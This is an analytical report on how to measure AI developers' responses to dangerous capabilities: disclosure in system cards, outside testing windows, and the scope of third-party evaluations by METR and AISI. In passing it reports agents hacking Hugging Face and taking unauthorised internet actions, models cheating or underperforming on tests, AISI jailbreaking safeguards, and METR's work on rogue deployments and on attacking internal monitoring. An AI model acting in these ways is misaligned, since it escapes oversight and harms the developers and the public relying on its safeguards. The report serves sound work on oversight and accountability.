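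**Hazardous detail.** In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it would not publish some sensitive thresholds and results, but had shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. It also published no results from its nuclear testing with the US Department of Energy. STREAM gives credit for a withheld detail only if the developer states in the card that it has shared the detail with an independent party, and that party vouches for it. The danger of disclosure also explains only some omissions. A sample question about a pathogen could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how the number of questions or the experts' qualifications would.

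**Saturated tests.** A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic considered a virology test saturated by the time of Opus 4, because its previous model had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. Dropping a saturated test loses little information, but keeping it can't show that a model is below a threshold either, so the developer should add a harder test or treat the model as more dangerous. If it does neither, readers have lost evidence they need. Comparing the model to the previous one instead is not enough, because a series of small increases can cross a threshold without any one looking alarming. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in the Opus 4 card.

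**Material moved elsewhere.** Since February 2026, Anthropic has split its reporting between system cards, which each cover a new release, and Risk Reports, which cover all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how the model affects the previous Risk Report. STREAM counts only what is in the card itself, because readers easily miss evidence scattered across several documents. That is sensible for judging a single card, but it would treat material moved to a Risk Report as if it were no longer disclosed.

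The analyst can separate the two by calculating a second score that covers everything the developer had published by release day. If only the card's score falls, the developer has moved the detail to another document. If both scores fall and a later Risk Report restores the detail, the developer published it late, possibly by several months. The second score also helps with older cards. Anthropic described its safeguards for Opus 4 more fully in a separate report on its ASL-3 protections, so including that report would probably raise the safeguard item from half a point to a full point.

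An omission is a **real loss** if the developer used to publish the detail, the detail would still be useful, no independent party vouches for it, and no other public document contains it. The analyst should record this as a weakening of the developer's account. Google's unpublished evaluations of the updated Gemini 3 Deep Think nearly fit this description.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

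The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Its scores seem to already show how disclosure has changed over time.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Public information |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports submitted by the companies |
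| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | New indicators; company reports, or public information for six companies |

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues ran the second edition only six months after the first. Much of the rise came from the new method, which let companies publish information in the reports they submitted. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, and that the mix of companies changed as well. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores fell by 5 points for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. The fall of about 17 points in the average therefore overstates the change at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

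Even if the indicators stayed the same, the index would measure only indirectly how developers respond to danger. About 11 of the 100 indicators in 2025 concern risk tests, safeguards built into the model, protection against theft or risk thresholds. Most of the others cover topics such as training data, energy use and the number of users. A company that stopped disclosing everything in the first group would lose only about 11 points, and it could lose 20 points for reasons unrelated to a model crossing a danger threshold.

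A company's score can also depend more on the choice of index than on the company's behaviour. xAI scored 14 in the 2025 edition, near the bottom, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) put it among the leaders at about 80%. In that study, three language models searched for public documentation and voted on how complete it was, and safety tests and critical risks carried 45% of the weight. The method costs less than $3 for 50 AI models, but the three language models can all make the same mistake, so their results need checking against human coders.

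The 11 relevant indicators would be more useful on their own than the overall score. A trend in them would have to start from 2025, because earlier editions used different indicators. It would also need at least one more edition with the same wording.

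## Measure the time from determination to release

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model has to decide how long to spend on safeguards and outside tests before releasing it. If competition is pushing developers to hurry, the time between finding the ability and releasing the model should get shorter. Dates are also harder to make vague than descriptions of safeguards, although developers leave many dates out.

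### Four intervals

An analyst should measure four intervals separately, because a longer interval is not always a better one.

| Interval | Start and end | Where to find the dates | What a longer interval suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | First use by the developer's staff, to release | System cards | More experience with the model, but also more exposure to it inside the company |
| Safeguard lag | Determination, to the day the required safeguards are running | System cards, safeguard reports, policy changelogs | A slower response |
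| Release interval | Determination, to release | Announcements, system cards, securities filings | More time to act, if the developer used it |
| Testing window | Outside testers gain access, to the day they lose it or the model comes out | Testers' reports, system cards | More thorough testing |

Internal use belongs on the list because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that testing just before release is standard for products such as cars, which mainly put the consumer at risk. An AI model also poses risks to the company that builds it, and through that company to others. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

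Before Anthropic let staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, its first such review. The model passed, but its most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. For this danger, the day before internal use began mattered most, and none of the four intervals captures it. The analyst should therefore also record the length of any such review that a developer discloses.

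All four intervals have missing dates. Anthropic dated the first internal use of Mythos Preview, but its cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe extensive internal use before release without giving a start date. Developers usually publish a determination on release day without disclosing when they made it, so the safeguard lag and the release interval tend to lack a true starting date. Testing windows are the best documented of the four, but only for some companies.

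"Release" can also mean giving a model to selected partners or to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public in June. The analyst should record both dates, because a partner release exposes far fewer people to the risk.

### Outside testing windows

Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the published testing windows for models up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and Chen spot-checked and corrected it, so the list needs checking, but it quotes the original system cards and testers' reports. The table below adds later models from Anthropic's system cards, TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).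 AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about seven months before release; access time not stated |
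| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About two and a half months before release, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 6 days and 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
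| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI; Apollo | 3 working days; one week; not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | AISI; METR | "Compressed" and unfinished at release; not stated |
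| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR; AISI | 10 business days; none before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | AISI | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | AISI; METR | Not stated |

The table's early rows measure something different from the later ones, so the apparent drop in windows from months to days is not a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI's recruited experts probed successive versions of GPT-4o over several months, whereas METR ran a set of evaluations on one or two versions of each later model. Following one tester's work for one developer is safer.

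On that basis, the record is mixed. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from 6–12 days for the o1 models to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with Anthropic's models grew from about one week in February 2025 to ten business days in September 2026. CAISI had one week for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. AISI's time with Anthropic's models is the only series with a clear fall, from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before release, but how long it had is not public.

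Small differences in the table mean little unless the figures have the same source. OpenAI said the work on o3 took 15 days, while METR said the same work took three weeks. That gap of about six days is larger than the drop in AISI's time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

There is also an outside yardstick. The EU's Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5 is the only model since o1 for which a published window may have reached it. METR received access on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 business days later, though it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the end. METR had half the recommended time for Mythos 5.1, and AISI had

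$$\frac{3}{20} = 15\%$$

of it for Opus 4.6.

A short testing window can leave an outside tester without a conclusion, as happened to Apollo with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo had at most 12 days before release and has indicated that it had less. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. The analyst should record this as "tested, no conclusion", because listing Apollo only as an outside tester would make the testing look more complete than it was.

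Where enough outside testers publish their access times, the median would be a better summary figure than the longest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release. For one developer with nine outside testing groups, this was more than two weeks and at most three. The figure would be the same if the other eight groups had had one day each.

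Developers often do not disclose how long outside testing lasted. Twelve of Chen's thirteen entries concern OpenAI or Anthropic, and the only one for Google DeepMind dates from early 2024. Chen warns that many other models had outside testing of undisclosed length. Even a long system card can omit this information. For Mythos 5, Anthropic published METR's findings and AISI's findings on cyber abilities, cyber safeguards and alignment. Only AISI's account of the safeguards gives any times, and it does not give a total. The undisclosed testing periods could be longer or shorter than the published ones, so averaging the published ones does not give an industry average.

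### The testers' accounts

Complaints about rushed testing predate most of the crossings. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. Testers had six months to review GPT-4 and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. For newer models they sometimes had less than a week, as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* also reported. One person testing o3 said that testing had been more thorough "when [the technology] was less important".

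OpenAI did not dispute the figures in either of its replies. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The published record partly supports the story. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, which fits the six months that the testers remembered. However, METR's work on o3 took at least 15 days, so not every tester had "less than a week". The most worrying detail is the discovery that took two months, because none of the table's windows for models after GPT-4o would have been long enough for it. But GPT-4's testers were working out how to test a new kind of system, while later testers start with established methods.

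The GPT-4 comparison is useful as history but is a poor baseline for measuring how developers respond when a model crosses a threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it had no safety framework and had declared no thresholds.

Testers were making similar complaints in July 2026. Some told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they could use it. This means that a window can shrink without getting any shorter on the calendar. If four groups share a connection equally and all of them reach the cap, each can run only as many tests in 14 days as it could run alone in

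$$\frac{14}{4} = 3.5 \text{ days}.$$

(The number of groups is invented.) Meanwhile the tests have grown and use more computing power. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows are short and access is limited because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testers probably understate the problem in public. However, people who are unhappy with their access are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence that some testers felt short of time, but it can't supply entries for the table because it gives no models or dates for the shortened windows.

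### Three releases worked through

Anthropic's three releases of Mythos-class models between April and September 2026 show how far the public dates go.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7 April, partners only | 9 June | 1 September |
| Internal use | 42 days | Start not dated | Start not dated |
| Safeguard lag, known chemical and biological weapons | Zero or less | Zero or less | Zero or less |
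| Release interval | Zero in public | Zero in public | Zero in public |
| Testing window | Not stated | Two to three days behind AISI's interim results on safeguards | METR 10 business days, AISI none |

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before partners received it. Another 63 days passed before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, so the time from first internal use of this class of model to general release was

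$$42 + 63 = 105 \text{ days}.$$

This figure applies to the class rather than to a single model, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on a newer model than Mythos Preview.

The 63 days are the clearest recorded case of a developer withholding a dangerous ability from the public while it built safeguards. They do not count as a release interval because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so there was no determination to measure from. An analyst should list them separately as a voluntary delay.

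The nine-week delay was meant to make Fable 5's cyber safeguards strong enough, but outside testers had very little of that time to attack the finished version. Within a few hours of receiving the final launch version from Anthropic, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one. AISI's published findings therefore rest on two or three days of work. AISI called them interim results from a "compressed testing window" and was still testing when the model came out. It also cautioned that the time its testers needed did not measure the safeguards' robustness, because the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

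The safeguard lag looks much better. Anthropic had been running its ASL-3 filters for biological weapons since May 2025, about a year before it determined that Fable 5 needed them, so the lag in this case is negative.

### Determinations announced on release day

All three models have a release interval of zero, and so does Claude Opus 4. It would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic made these decisions in a hurry, or that it made them carefully. Let $D$ be the day the developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, $A$ the day it announces this and $R$ the day of release. Then

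$$R - D = (R - A) + (A - D).$$

Outsiders can see only $R - A$, the time from announcement to release. When the developer announces the determination in a system card on release day, $R - A$ is zero and the full interval from determination to release is $A - D$, which is private. $R - A$ is zero whether the company made the determination that morning or made it two months earlier and spent the time on safeguards. The correct entry is "zero in public, true interval unknown".

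Other dates sometimes limit how long the interval could have been. Anthropic assessed Fable 5 under version 3.3 of its policy, which it had adopted two weeks before the release, so the formal determination under that version came at most 14 days before release. Staff may have reached the same view earlier. More rarely, a company warns the public before release. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and released it in September. The warning gave outsiders some notice, but it was not a determination.

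The interval can also be negative. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and disclosed the next day that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If the determination applied to Mythos 5.2, the interval would be minus one day. Anthropic says the determination rests on future models, in which case the interval has not properly begun.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic estimated the rate of progress at 1.88 times, just short of the required doubling, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of the 100 recalculations behind it gave 2 or more. Those figures neither show nor rule out that the model crossed the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a crossing. The table should include both readings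 of Mythos 5.2, one in which it crossed the threshold and one in which it did not.

Developers could solve most of this, without helping attackers, by publishing a short list of dates with each system card: first internal use, first worrying result, determination, activation of safeguards, start and end of each tester's access, and release.

### Whether a shorter time means a weaker response

If the dates show that a developer moved faster than last time, several innocent explanations are possible. The record allows at least a rough test of each.

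Better tools may have made testers quicker, which could explain shorter windows for routine tests but not for Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5. AISI's jailbreak within a few hours shows that a short test can find a real weakness, but it is much harder for a short test to show that there is none. For the strongest models, designing the tests is often the slow part, and Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 for that reason. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it would first have had to build harder tasks. It told Anthropic that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information.

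A new model may also be only a small step beyond one that outsiders have already examined. This argument fits Mythos 5 on cyberattacks, where AISI found that it performed much like Mythos Preview, but not Mythos Preview itself, which Anthropic described as a larger jump than most. Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, gives a rough measure of step size. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 on this index and Claude Opus 5, its previous best, at 160.7, a difference well within the margin of error. METR still had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, which is reasonable for a small step.

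Frequent small releases create a different problem, because several short testing windows may not allow the same tests as one long window. Between late September 2025 and early February 2026, AISI tested Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for less than three weeks in total. Its testers had to start over with each model and could not have run any experiment that needs a month. When a developer releases more often, the analyst should report the longest continuous window in each half-year as well as the window for each model.

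Earlier access can make up for a short final window. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). However, a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, may differ from the released model. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer checkpoint did so in six of ten, though with so few attempts the rise could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before (AISI's results are quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

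The tested model can also be stronger than the released one. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Early access should therefore count in full only if the developer discloses how the released model differs or the tester repeats its main tests on the final version.

The best explanation is that the developer had its safeguards ready. A company with working filters can respond to a crossing on the same day, so a long delay would be a sign of poor preparation. Anthropic also launched sooner without obviously weakening protection. It wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", leaving precision for later, which meant that users had many harmless requests refused. Help Net Security reported that by November Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and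 Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust. It is harder to know whether the early launch also reduced safety, since AISI had not finished its testing.

A shorter testing window is therefore decent evidence of weakening if the developer and tester are the same, the model is more than a small step from the previous one, and the tester reports that it lacked the time to reach a conclusion. Opus 4.6 comes close to meeting these conditions. AISI's window fell from six working days to three, and another tester could not give an assessment, although CAISI's window was unchanged. For the other three intervals, a change in length shows little unless the analyst knows how the developer used the time.

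AISI's lack of pre-launch access to Mythos 5.1 should be interpreted more cautiously. TNW relays a *Financial Times* report that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch, while comparable US organisations had access. UK officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, and Anthropic gave no public explanation. Security concerns are another possible reason. In earlier AISI tests, agents running on Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet, and Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. Whatever the cause, AISI had no chance to produce findings that could change the safeguards before launch. The entry should record a weaker response on this item and mark the cause as unknown.

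### Delays imposed by government

In June 2026 the US government began to affect release dates directly, so some delays from then on can't be used to judge the developer's caution. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, and it restored access 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

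The release interval should end on 9 June, when Anthropic chose to release the model. Using 1 July instead would overstate how long the company chose to wait by 22 days. The 19 days of delay imposed by others should be recorded in a separate column.

The safeguards are harder to separate from the government's action. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier for cyberattacks, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier should count as an improvement in the response, but with a note that it followed a government order and so isn't evidence of what Anthropic does without one.

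OpenAI's GPT-5.6 poses a different problem. Lawfare reports that OpenAI at first limited the model's release at the government's request. The limit applied from the start, so there is no earlier date on which OpenAI showed that it was ready to release the model to everyone. The time to general release is therefore only an upper bound on the delay OpenAI would have chosen itself. Including such cases in the main series would make developers appear more patient in the summer of 2026, even though the government was responsible for part of the delay.

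## Measure the scope of third-party testing

A longer testing window helps only if testers can examine something that matters. Two weeks of prompting a finished product will reveal different problems than two weeks with the company's internal records, and neither will help outsiders much if the developer can suppress the results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time. They point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. An analyst also needs to know how independent the testers are, what they may publish, and whether their findings can affect the release.

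### Break scope into parts

The analyst should start by listing the dangers in the developer's framework and marking the ones that an outside body has examined. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for four: known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published on 20 October, and a review of the automated research section, published on 5 November. SecureBio was still reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Counting only METR's two published reviews, coverage of the August report was

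$$\frac{2}{4} = 50\%.$$

The measure would reach 100% if SecureBio's review covers both weapons thresholds and Anthropic allows the review to be published. It would still leave out cyberattacks, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them.

The analyst then scores each engagement on six items, with the same points and the same "open" entries as for system cards.

| Item | Half a point | Full point |
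|---|---|---|
| Model access | Testers run their own tests on the final model or a near-final version | They also see its reasoning and test a version without refusals |
| Internal information | The developer answers questions or shares drafts | Testers also see internal data that the developer does not publish |
| Independence | The tester takes no payment from the developer | The tester also has no other ties to the developer, which did not choose it |
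| Right to publish | The tester can publish, but the developer can approve or cut the text | The tester needs no approval and can publicly dispute any cuts |
| Public evidence | The tester says what kind of evidence is missing | The evidence that mattered most is public |
| Effect on the decision | The developer receives the findings before it decides | It also says what it changed, or promised beforehand how it would respond |

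The full point for model access has two conditions because tests of a finished model can understate its abilities. The model may refuse a dangerous request it could carry out, and an attacker may later find a way round the refusal. It may also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating.

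The six scores should stay separate, because in a total better access could cancel out a loss of publication rights.

### METR's list of evaluations

One shortcut is to count how often outsiders test a company's models. METR's public list of its evaluations shows six done in partnership with a developer in 2025 and two in 2026 up to late November (GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September). By this count, outside testing fell by two-thirds in a year when models were crossing more thresholds.

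But the evaluation list leaves out a lot of METR's work with developers. The table below adds the entries from METR's *Updates* page and *Featured Research*.

| METR's work with developers | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of models | 6 | 2 |
| Reviews of a developer's methods or risk reports | 2 | 4 |
| Attacks on a developer's internal monitoring | 0 | 2 |
| Investigations of incidents | 0 | 1 |
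| Broader risk assessment exercises | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

With everything included, the count rises from 8 to 11. Even the first row is unreliable, because METR's list omits three models it tested in 2026 (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and an early version of Mythos 5.2), and one of the list's six entries for 2025 covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which both came out in 2024.

The total isn't a good measure of scope either, because it counts each entry as one even though they differ so much in size. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the incident investigation, studying how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. One of the two exercises took 11 weeks.

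Attacks on monitoring should get more weight than their number suggests, because they can show whether a safeguard works, whereas a reviewer reading a risk report can judge only whether its argument holds together. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, this time with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

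Still, the fall in the first row may reflect a real loss. People can learn about the model they are about to use from an evaluation published with its release, but not from a company-wide review every few months. The company may also release several models between reviews. The analyst should therefore report separate figures for the share of major releases that an outside body tested beforehand and the depth of any wider reviews.

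### The exercise of February and March 2026

METR ran the first of its two broader exercises from 16 February to 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes it as an assessment of companies rather than particular models, which METR could repeat periodically without waiting for a model release.

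Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

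METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

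The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, but they could still influence it. Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

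The report is good evidence about the industry in early 2026, but because of that last choice it offers almost no evidence about whether one company was responding more weakly than another.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The dates of the second exercise, August to October 2026, match those of METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

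METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". According to its summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews, with a scope agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

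METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

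The estimate could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The study's most dramatic figure comes from informal Slack polls, in which staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave this figure little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own speed, and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't necessarily speed up the company's progress by the same amount.

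The access changed the headline figure only a little. An Anthropic system card had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders could not have worked out the cause, however. METR needed the company's records to be confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the data seem to have changed the evaluators' minds.

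**Redactions.** METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public version does not make its evidence transparent and that readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

A small calculation shows what readers lost. If progress is running at twice the old rate, the increase is 1 on a scale where the old rate is also 1. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without it would be

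$$2 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

times the old one. If AI accounts for only 50%, the rate without it would be 1.5 times. (This treats the causes as adding up neatly, which they may not.) In the first case Anthropic would lose most of the acceleration if it stopped using AI for research, and in the second it would keep half. The share therefore matters a great deal for deciding what to do, and outsiders have very little with which to check it.

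Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one, since a recipe for faster AI research would increase the danger METR was measuring. But Anthropic decided what to redact, and the redactions also protect its commercial position.

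On the same day, METR also published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had said in the report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other non-public data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

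This is the clearest case so far of outside access correcting a developer's account of a danger. METR (2026) had already criticised the reasoning in the February Risk Report, writing in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. By November, METR could also say that the company had publicly understated its own progress, which no reader could have shown from the public report. The understatement may have been an honest mistake, since Anthropic has admitted that it once identified such an acceleration only after it occurred.

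Anthropic had published its report by 14 August, so readers had only the company's version for at least 83 days before the correction.

Together, the two documents should count as a stronger response on access and a limited one on disclosure. METR had the data and reached a conclusion unfavorable to the company's previous report, so its finding that progress had roughly doubled deserves more trust than a company's own statement, though less than a result that a second group could reproduce.

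### Who controls the findings

None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed contains a promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings. A developer could therefore delay, soften or block a tester's report without breaking its own framework. Any protection testers have comes from individual contracts, which the public rarely sees.

Some of the terms came out in October 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Days later Anthropic announced a system with three tiers, which CNA describes:

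- **First tier.** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- **Third tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee. Only METR is in this tier.

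Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, which, unlike a bank, can choose its inspectors and end the arrangement when it likes. But METR's right to dispute redactions is a gain, because METR can tell readers that a cut was unjustified without revealing what the company cut.

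OpenAI has promised a similar approach, and UA.News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed an agreement with the White House to conduct independent evaluations. An analyst should record these as promises until the evaluation reports are published.

Independence is harder to score. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access and credits to run their models. It also advises developers on their frameworks and later reviews how they apply them. In its report on the February exercise, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. Under the scoring rule, METR gets half a point. For anyone to earn the full point, a regulator or a common fund would have to assign the testers.

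Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a second source on these terms. Its company survey has six questions about outside testing before release, including payment, governance ties and publication rights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The answers come from the companies, so an analyst should check them against the testers' accounts where available.

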